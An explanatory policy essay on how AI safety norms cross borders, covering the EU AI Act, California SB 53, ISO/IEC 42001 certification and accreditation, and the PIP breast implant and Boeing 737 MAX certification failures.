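# How formal institutions sustain AI safety norms across borders

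## How a safety rule made in one country can bind a developer in another

An AI safety norm is a shared requirement for how developers build, test, secure or monitor an AI system, whether or not a law backs it. Companies in a handful of countries build the most capable systems, and people in almost every country use them, but the authorities that enforce safety rules mostly have powers only at home. A regulator in Nairobi, for example, cannot enter a company's office in San Francisco and demand its test results. Whether a norm holds abroad therefore depends on the institutions that support it and how much influence they have over foreign companies.

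Two norms recur in recent AI laws. A developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, before releasing it, and should report serious incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act contains both. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission explains that the provider of such a model must evaluate it and report serious incidents if it poses "systemic risks." California's version is a 2025 statute, SB 53, whose text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

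Some norms apply to an AI system and others to the procedures of the organisation behind it. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it meets a requirement like "The model must refuse this kind of request 99 times in 100". To check a requirement like "The company must have a documented process for choosing its tests", an auditor reads files and interviews staff, and a company can pass this audit even if its model is dangerous.

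*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) shows how exact a product norm can be. A European specification for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 tests fixes the number of experiments, who administers them, what to record and the threshold for a pass. Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing like it for AI. Their explanation is that engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, but have to test a machine-learning system as a whole and can infer little from the results about situations they didn't test. The people who write AI standards therefore rely on governance procedures. SB 53 does too. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, but sets no test or threshold for a pass.

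### Four institutions

Standards bodies write technical standards, which are voluntary until a law, contract or court makes them binding. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, lists the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) among the prominent standards bodies. Their committees work by consensus, which takes time. Standards bodies do not look for breaches and have almost no means of punishing them. ISO accepts complaints about false certificates, but it sends the complainant to the certifier first and does not guarantee a resolution.

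Certification brings in outside auditors to look for breaches, usually on visits that the company expects and pays for. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), formally defines it as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". The sanction for a breach is to refuse or withdraw the certificate, and how much that hurts the company depends on whether a customer or a law requires the certificate.

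A liability regime makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. The victim finds the breach, their lawyers investigate, and a court orders damages. Claimants usually have to prove carelessness, though under strict liability it is enough to prove that the product was defective. Nobody has to foresee the harm, which is an advantage with a technology this new. But no case begins until someone has suffered harm, traced it to the product and found the money to sue.

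Doctors and, in many places, engineers need a professional licence to practise legally. The licensing board mostly learns of breaches from complaints, and it can suspend or revoke the licence. The penalty falls on a person instead of a company, so an engineer who signs off on bad work risks their own licence. People who train AI models generally don't need a licence.

### From standard to accreditation

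A certificate is useful abroad only if people who do not know the company trust it, and a chain of organizations exists to establish that trust. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the company's practices with the standard and issue a certificate if satisfied. An accreditation body, often a national one, vouches for the certification body's competence and impartiality.

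Accreditors vouch for one another by inspecting each other against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit registered in New Zealand, has run this system worldwide since 1 January 2026. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) describes how it replaced two older bodies, one for certifiers and one for laboratories, and took over their recognition arrangements. UKAS, the British accreditor, sums up the principle behind these arrangements as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

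The weakness of this chain is that each body vouches for the one below it, but only the auditor at the bottom routinely examines the company. Accreditation is also optional. ISO fairly points out that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable, but buyers then have to check for themselves whether it is reputable.

### Five routes across a border

The most direct way is to make compliance a condition of selling in a market, as the EU does with its AI Act. According to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant article, the Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. It doesn't apply to a developer with no sales and no users in the EU. A model provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative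 inside it before selling there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so that the authorities have someone in the EU they can contact and hold to the rules.

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts approvals or certificates that another has issued. Governments sign such agreements with each other, and accreditors have their own. The accreditors' agreements help a certificate gain acceptance across borders, but they don't require anyone to ask for one, so IAF used its launch notice to urge regulators to start citing the new arrangement in their laws.

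Contracts and public procurement can bind a foreign developer to a safety rule without a treaty or a regulator. A bank can refuse to buy from an American supplier that lacks a particular certificate, and a ministry can write the same condition into a tender. The ICC, whose members would rather meet one international standard than many national ones, recommends using standards this way. The buyer checks compliance, and a seller that breaches the condition loses the deal. These conditions protect only what the buyer cares about, which may not include harm to third parties.

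Courts in many countries will also hear claims against a foreign company that does business or causes harm on their territory. Collecting damages is harder if the company keeps no assets there, because the winner has to ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment, and that court may decline.

Of the ways a rule can cross borders, treaties depend on the most people agreeing. A treaty binds states, and each state must then bind its own companies. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), the legal scholar Anu Bradford says this kind of harmonisation is particularly difficult where states disagree about the benefits of global standards, and that nothing guarantees enforcement afterwards. Much of what governments have agreed on AI is less binding than a treaty. The OECD's 38 member countries, the EU and nine others formally support the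 OECD's AI Principles, but no company pays a fine for ignoring them.

In the United Nations University report *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) name harmonisation, standardisation, reciprocity and cooperation as the key ways to connect national rules. All four need agreement across borders, whereas a single legislature can impose a market-access condition. They also note that when a government cites a voluntary standard in legislation, it in effect makes that standard a legal requirement.

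### The Brussels effect

A market-access rule binds a company only for what it sells in that market. Sometimes the company follows the rule everywhere regardless. This is the Brussels effect, which Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, set out as a way for the EU to export its rules without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Bradford separates a de facto effect, where firms adopt EU rules worldwide to avoid the cost of running several regimes, from a de jure effect, where foreign governments copy the rules into their own law. Five conditions must all hold:

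1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies cannot skip it.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to turn market size into working rules.
3. It has the political will to make those rules strict.
4. The target is inelastic, meaning it cannot move away. Capital can leave a strict jurisdiction; consumers mostly can't.
5. Production is non-divisible, meaning the company prefers one version for the whole world to a laxer one where the law allows it.

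The theory depends mostly on non-divisibility, which can have several causes. A global merger cannot go ahead country by country, so the strictest authority decides for all. Separate versions of a product may be technically awkward or too expensive, or a firm may not want to be seen treating some customers worse than Europeans. Privacy is the standard example. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that multinationals more often than not found it efficient to apply rules like those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, across all their operations.

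Before the AI Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's AI regime would have a Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* treats such forecasts as speculation while much of the Act's implementation is unfinished. Political will has also wavered. An amending regulation has delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Mondaq, *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law*, 2026).

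Bradford's theory suggests that the Brussels effect would spread dangerous-capability testing much further than incident reporting. A developer trains one model at great expense and sells it everywhere, so a test it runs to satisfy EU rules also covers the model it sells in Brazil. Reporting is easier to divide by country, because the company can send an incident report to EU regulators without sending one to Brazil's. Safeguards fall somewhere in between, since a company can switch on a filter for European users alone.

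### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in California trains a model and sells it through a cloud service in Ireland, and a manufacturer in Brazil builds it into a product.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. That developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but no inspector verifies them. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

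SB 53's duty to report safety incidents has no limit on where the harm occurs, so on its face it would require a developer to tell California about a fatal loss of control over its model in São Paulo. But these reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the statute lists only California and U.S. federal bodies as permitted recipients, which leaves out Brazil's government.

A provider that sells a model in Ireland places it on the EU market. It must notify the European Commission if the model poses systemic risk, and must give technical documentation to EU and national authorities on request. Irish regulators are mainly involved once someone turns the model into a system, such as a tool that a bank uses. Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains how an Irish statute in force since 31 July 2026 divides the work. The Central Bank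 supervises financial firms, the Data Protection Commission covers personal data, and a new AI Office of Ireland coordinates. Their officers can inspect premises unannounced, reverse-engineer products and issue prohibition notices. For most breaches, companies that supply or use AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If nobody appeals a fine, the High Court must still confirm it. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far higher than California's.

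Brazil has the least law to apply to the developer, although its citizens are the ones using the product. Its framework bill on AI passed the Senate in December 2024. On 5 November 2026 the bill was still waiting for a committee opinion in the lower house, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The article also considers it unsettled whether the bill would cover American developers. Most of the bill would take effect 730 days after publication, so not before late 2028.

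The Senate's text would put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating oversight, as Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara* reports. General-purpose systems would need a risk assessment before going on the market. Companies would do the assessment themselves, according to Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024), which describes the version a Senate committee approved days before the vote.

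Brazil still has some protection. A São Paulo court is hearing a case that news publishers brought against Meta and has already issued an injunction under existing law. The case concerns copyright rather than safety, but it shows that a court can act against an American developer without an AI statute. The cloud service's contract may also forbid the manufacturer certain uses and let the service cut off access if the manufacturer breaks the terms. If people in the EU use the Brazilian product's output, the AI Act applies to the manufacturer too, though the manufacturer may not expect this.

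### Three questions

The same three questions apply to any institution meant to keep a safety norm in force, whether it is a statute or a certificate.

Compliance may be checked by the developer itself, an auditor it pays, a public inspector, or a court after someone has been harmed. Who checks matters more for norms about procedures, where well-kept records can be mistaken for evidence that a system is safe.

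The maximum fine for a breach means little without the company's revenue and a rough idea of how often fines are collected. A breach can also lead to a lost contract, a withdrawn certificate, exclusion from a market or the end of a career.

A safety rule made in one country does not bind developers who never sell there or companies too small to meet the law's thresholds. It also leaves out people like the Brazilian customers, who are affected by the model's failures while the duties to test it and report on it are owed to authorities in Sacramento and Brussels.

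## ISO/IEC 42001: a worldwide certificate for AI management

The Brazilian manufacturer could ask its American supplier for a certificate that doesn't depend on either country's laws. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation handles its AI. It follows the pattern of ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can apply it, and certification is voluntary. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs an organisation's processes but leaves what counts as a high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

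### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires a company to work out who has a stake in its AI and decide which activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 deals with planning, and clause 7 with staff, competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans, clause 9 to monitor and audit itself, and clause 10 to correct what went wrong. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these clauses into 159 questions that an auditor could ask one at a time.

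Clause 6, the most important clause for safety, requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and rates the risks of its AI. In the impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The company then decides how to treat each risk, and a designated manager must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

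To help companies treat risks, Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. One calls for documented measures to verify and validate an AI system, and another for a deployment plan and a check that the company's release requirements have been met. Others cover monitoring after release and a plan for telling users about incidents. A company can leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability. None of the controls specifies a particular test or pass mark.

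### Getting and keeping the certificate

Certification follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They class each failure to meet a requirement as a minor or a major nonconformity. The certifier can accept a credible plan to fix a minor one. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate.

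The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit of part of the system each year and a fuller recertification audit before it expires. The certifier can also visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint. If a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the standard, or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem remains, the certifier then withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

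The heaviest penalty a certifier can impose is to withdraw the certificate, and what a company loses as a result can change with the law. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes.

Auditing AI takes knowledge that an auditor of factories or payroll systems may lack. ISO therefore published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, which adds to the requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). To prevent conflicts of interest, the new standard bars certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies. Clients still choose and pay their auditors, and economists have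 tested the effects of this arrangement by experiment.

The new rules also require certifiers to calculate audit time according to whether the client produces, develops, provides or uses AI. In India, though, NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) specifies no industry sectors, so the same accreditation covers audits of a hospital that bought a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models. The certifier has to define for itself what its auditors need to know about each client.

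### Who holds one, and for what

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport followed, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, which is doubtful because Amazon Web Services had announced an accredited one in November 2024. Both companies were certified before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors, was published, so their auditors worked without its final version.

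Amazon's announcement listed Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe as the services in scope. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service, so customers can't infer from it how another company trained or tested a model available there.

A company has considerable freedom to decide what its certificate covers. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from AIQI, a group that works on AI standards, describes the standard's concept of an organisation as flexible. A developer could in principle certify the division that sells to businesses and leave out the one that trains the models, so a buyer should read the certificate's scope statement first.

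Many more organisations are interested in the standard than are certified to it. The British certifier BSI (2026) published research with one of its announcements in which 26% of organisations reported taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. A company can align with the standard without being audited, and BSI sells the audits, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies have been independently checked.

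### Whether the certificate is accepted abroad

The international arrangement between accreditors gives two kinds of assurance, described in IAF's *Scopes*, the archived list from before Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI) took over. Under a "main scope", such as management systems certification, certificates are "equally reliable" because all the certifiers meet the same standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under a "sub-scope", certificates are also "equivalent" because the certified organisations all meet a common standard. ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 each have a sub-scope.

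ISO/IEC 42001 had no recognised scope in the worldwide arrangement as of mid-2026. It is missing from IAF's archived list and from the nine management standards that, according to deGRANDSON's *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, Global ACI had endorsed as of April 2026. ANAB, an American accreditor, accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, but its *International Recognition* page, which has news from as late as July 2026, does not list AI management among the accreditor's recognised scopes.

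Asia and the Pacific moved sooner. The region's accreditors have their own arrangement, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, and its September 2025 list of endorsed documents includes both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 (APAC, 2025). An overview from APAC (2026) also names AI management systems among the arrangement's scopes. But an accreditor must be recognized for each scope separately. ANAB also belongs to the Asia-Pacific arrangement, and its scopes there do not include AI management. Nor do those of Hong Kong's accreditor, judging by the activities listed in HKAS's *Multilateral/Mutual Recognition Arrangements (MRA)*.

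Companies in the field disagree about how much this gap matters. deGRANDSON, which sells training courses on ISO standards, says that accreditation for a standard that is not on the list has no international recognition. DQS, a German certifier with ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, advertises its certificates as internationally recognised. The main scope gives DQS some support, because other accreditors accept that ANAB properly supervises certifiers of management systems. That acceptance does not cover how ANAB judges an auditor's knowledge of AI, which is what a foreign buyer would most want checked.

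The logos on a certificate offer some help. According to deGRANDSON, an ISO 9001 certificate usually carries the logos of the certifier, the accreditor and the international arrangement. The third appears only for endorsed standards, so a buyer should not expect to see it on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global ACI has designed a new mark to replace the old ones. According to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*, its members agreed in April 2026 to pause the introduction because they feared that launching the mark country by country would cause confusion.

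BSI has been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by three bodies, despite the promise of "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The Dutch accreditor RvA accredited it in December 2024 (BSI, 2024), UKAS in November 2025 (BSI, 2025), and the American accreditor ANAB in March 2026. BSI would have had little reason to go through the second and third assessments if the first accreditation had been accepted everywhere. It said the American accreditation would give "the US market and beyond" confidence.

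BSI's three accreditations don't prove that anyone rejected a Dutch-accredited certificate, only that BSI expected to sell more with an American one. Large certifiers often hold several accreditations even for ISO 9001, which the arrangement has covered for years, and customers seem to like a national logo they know. The certifier pays for the additional accreditations, and a developer still needs only one certificate.

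Some certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited. When BSI announced its British accreditation, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Sartoretto (2025) quotes a similar warning about cheap offers, given by Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier that Canada's accreditor approved for the standard. BSI and MHM Advisory both compete with the providers they warn about.

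### A certified company releases a dangerous model

Suppose a certified developer finds in testing that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and releases it anyway. Whether the developer has breached ISO/IEC 42001 depends on the commitments it had set for itself.

If the company's own procedure forbids releasing a model with this result, the release breaches clause 8.1, which requires a company to control its operations as planned. It also breaches the Annex A control on deployment, if the company adopted that control. An auditor who found the decision would probably record a major nonconformity. Clause 10.2 would then require the company to deal with the consequences, find the cause and prevent a repeat, perhaps by adding a second signature to the release form. The clause lets the company decide whether dealing with the consequences means withdrawing the model.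 If the auditor accepts the correction, the company keeps its certificate.

If the procedure leaves the decision to executives after they review the results, they could judge that the commercial benefit outweighs the danger, record their reasons and sign to accept the remaining risk. It would be hard to name a clause they had breached, because the standard requires criteria, an assessment and an approval, and the company could produce all three.

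A third company never tests its AI for biological weapons risks. The standard doesn't mention biological weapons, but an auditor who knows the field could object under clause 6.1.2 that the risk assessment missed an obvious danger, and could point to any law that requires such a test. An auditor who usually works with hospitals and airports might not think of the danger.

Timing weakens the check further. If the release comes a month after the surveillance audit, the next scheduled visit is about 11 months away, and the auditors will then look at only a sample of decisions. The certifier could make a special visit sooner, but only if it heard about the test result, most likely from an employee or an outside researcher.

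### What older management standards achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for studies of whether certified companies build safer AI, but researchers have studied older ISO management standards for decades. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and wages than the other survivors. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

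ISO 9001 is about quality, so any effect on injuries is a side effect, and the result is only a rough guide to what a safety standard could do. Matching also can't remove every difference between companies, since a firm that seeks a certificate may already have better managers than one that doesn't.

ISO 14001 is a closer parallel because it aims to reduce harm to outsiders. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulated as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were the ones that joined. This is good evidence that a standard that prescribes only procedures and has weak penalties can change physical results.

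Unlike most AI developers, however, those facilities had numerical limits under the Clean Air Act, visits from government inspectors, and engineers who knew how to measure chimney emissions. A management system helped them meet targets that somebody else had set. An AI developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mostly sets its own targets, so the finding may carry over only where a law or contract supplies them.

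An average can also hide firms that get certified without changing how they work. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001. Those that implemented it well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, although all held the same certificate. This is a serious defect for buyers abroad, who have little else to go on.

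### The case for auditing procedures

Defenders of the standard can answer that auditors can check procedures everywhere. A bank in Toronto and a hospital in Mumbai have no common test for a good AI system, but both can show who approved a system, which risks they considered and what they did after a complaint. With a general standard, buyers in both countries can ask for the same minimum, and the standard doesn't need rewriting whenever a new kind of model appears.

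Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can add that a certificate for a model would go out of date quickly. Developers change a model's weights, safety filters and instructions after release, and customers connect it to new data. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. If a developer reliably retests after each change, checking that routine may protect people for longer than checking one version of the model.

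I find this persuasive as a reason to audit procedures and much less so as a reason to stop there.

Canada's accreditor reached a similar view after running a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The pilot audited organisations against the draft standard and separately reviewed individual AI products and services. Sartoretto reports that the accreditor learned the standard is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety and forestry already have.

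Surve and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles. It met 89.9% of the audited requirements, but only 34.3% of those it met reached the level the researchers class as high assurance. The researchers made up the company and chose the cut-off, so the figures are not evidence about real certificate holders, but the example shows how a company could pass most of an audit with practices too immature for the risks involved.

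The same researchers also examined an October 2023 accident in San Francisco. A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with the person still underneath. Investigators criticized how Cruise communicated and reported the incident, and an audit of its management might have improved both. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian's location, and finding that kind of fault requires testing the vehicle itself.

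Certification of AI systems themselves is at an earlier stage. The EU's AI Act regulates individual systems, and European standards bodies have written a separate quality management standard for it, EN 18286. An international committee is working on ISO/IEC 42007, a standard on conformity assessment for AI systems, which the German accreditor DAkkS expects in late 2027. In the meantime, the Brazilian manufacturer would benefit from asking its supplier for the model's test results along with the certificate.

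## Certified products that failed abroad: breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two older industries have tried arrangements that AI rules now copy. From 1997 a German company, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants across Europe and far beyond. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and most other countries relied on that approval. Both products later harmed people far from the offices that issued the approvals.

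### What a notified body does

A notified body is a certifier, usually a private company, that an EU member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. It is called "notified" because the state notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it has authorised the body. A manufacturer may hire a notified body from any member state and pays its fees. Once the body approves a product, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU without seeking approval from each national authority. The AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems.

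Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, meaning the company's procedures for design, manufacture and final inspection. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design dossier, the file describing what the implant was made of and how it worked. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that PIP submitted its silicone implant on 25 February 2004 and that TÜV certified the design 19 days later, on 15 March.

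TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants themselves, according to its *PIP breast implants* (2023), which adds that EU law required it to certify the manufacturer's quality system. The CE mark therefore did not mean that a laboratory had tested the implants, just as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not mean that anyone has tested a model.

### Why the auditors missed the gel

In its dossier, PIP listed a medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap industrial gel instead. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach.

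PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel only when an audit was due. They also deleted purchases of that gel from the computerised purchasing records, but left the entries for NuSil's gel. Those entries showed that purchases had fallen sharply from 2002 and that PIP had bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the certified implants, as many as in the previous three years together.

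TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The Cour de cassation agreed with the lower court that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV answered that the comparison was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate one implant from PIP's other products and allow for existing stock, which TÜV said nobody does without a reason for suspicion. This argument is reasonable for a normal year, but much less convincing for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel.

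TÜV's other arguments are better. It pleaded that reported ruptures had stayed at around 0.04% until late 2009, in line with other manufacturers, and that nobody had told it when American authorities refused PIP's silicone implants in May 2000. If so, the certifier responsible for the European market didn't know that an American regulator had already refused the same product.

French health inspectors found the gel on 16 and 17 March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. PIP had exported 84% of its output to 64 countries, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). Courthouse News reports about 300,000 operations in 65 countries. About 30,000 French women received the implants, and more than 18,000 of them had them removed. DW's *PIP breast implants* cites a 2012 British report that found PIP implants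 ruptured at twice the rate of others.

According to the Spanish news agency EFE, the European certificate, known as the CE mark, helped the implants enter markets in more than 60 countries, many of them in Latin America. The implants were especially popular in Colombia and Venezuela. Women there depended on a German company's audits of a French factory, under an EU directive that had not been written for them.

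### Who could be made to pay

A French court sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud. The company was bankrupt and had no money for its victims, so they turned to its insurer and its certifier.

A French public authority ordered Allianz to insure PIP in 2005, after other insurers had refused. PIP could sell its implants in every EU member state, but the policy paid only for harm that occurred in France. A German woman who had received her implants in Germany in 2006 argued that this limit discriminated against her by nationality. She wanted €40,000, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* (2020). In case C-581/18, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) ruled against her because EU law as it stood did not govern the territorial limits of such a policy, so the ban on discrimination did not apply.

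The certifier's liability depended on what EU law requires of a notified body, a question that Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. National law determined whether patients could then claim damages.

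Under this rule, a certifier had to react to warning signs but had no general duty to look for them, so opening fewer files reduced its risk of finding something that obliged it to act. The French courts could hold TÜV liable because its auditors had checked the purchasing department. But TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims over the same fraud, the last of which became final in 2023, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

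Even in France the outcome changed several times:

- In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018.
- In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to more than 20,000 women, about €60 million in all.
- In February 2021 the Aix court upheld TÜV's liability in that second case. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their papers did not show that they carried the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).
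- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable in the first case, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault. It told the appeal court in Lyon to reconsider the damages, since the Aix court had made TÜV answer for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

Final compensation has come slowly. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won an average of €16,555. On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court awarded between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women: 341 British, 17 Bulgarian, 12 Irish and one Colombian. Their lawyer told EFE that a series of similar decisions was expected over the next two years.

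TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) still points out that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. Both findings can stand, because PIP deceived its certifier and the certifier overlooked an anomaly in records it had inspected. French lawyers now treat the second finding as settled. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 on a certifier's liability for inspections it should have made.

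Liability reached further across borders than the insurance did in this case. A Colombian woman won damages from TÜV, a German company, in a French court, though she waited almost 16 years after the scandal broke. A woman with the same implant who sued in Germany got nothing from TÜV.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has far more expertise than most public regulators, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. American law lets it delegate this work. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of employees who review and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose and paid them, and they worked alongside the colleagues whose designs they reviewed. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

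The MAX updated a 1960s design with larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose back down. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to require two kinds of measurement to trigger it. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and left it dependent on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

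The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time. When a Boeing technical pilot learned in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, he did not tell the FAA's training group. The group took MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and Boeing left it out of the flight manual.

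Boeing admitted these facts in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, which charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A Texas jury acquitted the pilot in 2022. Boeing's safety assessment also had a weakness that did not involve deception. It assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, but Boeing had not tested how they would cope with all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off at once.

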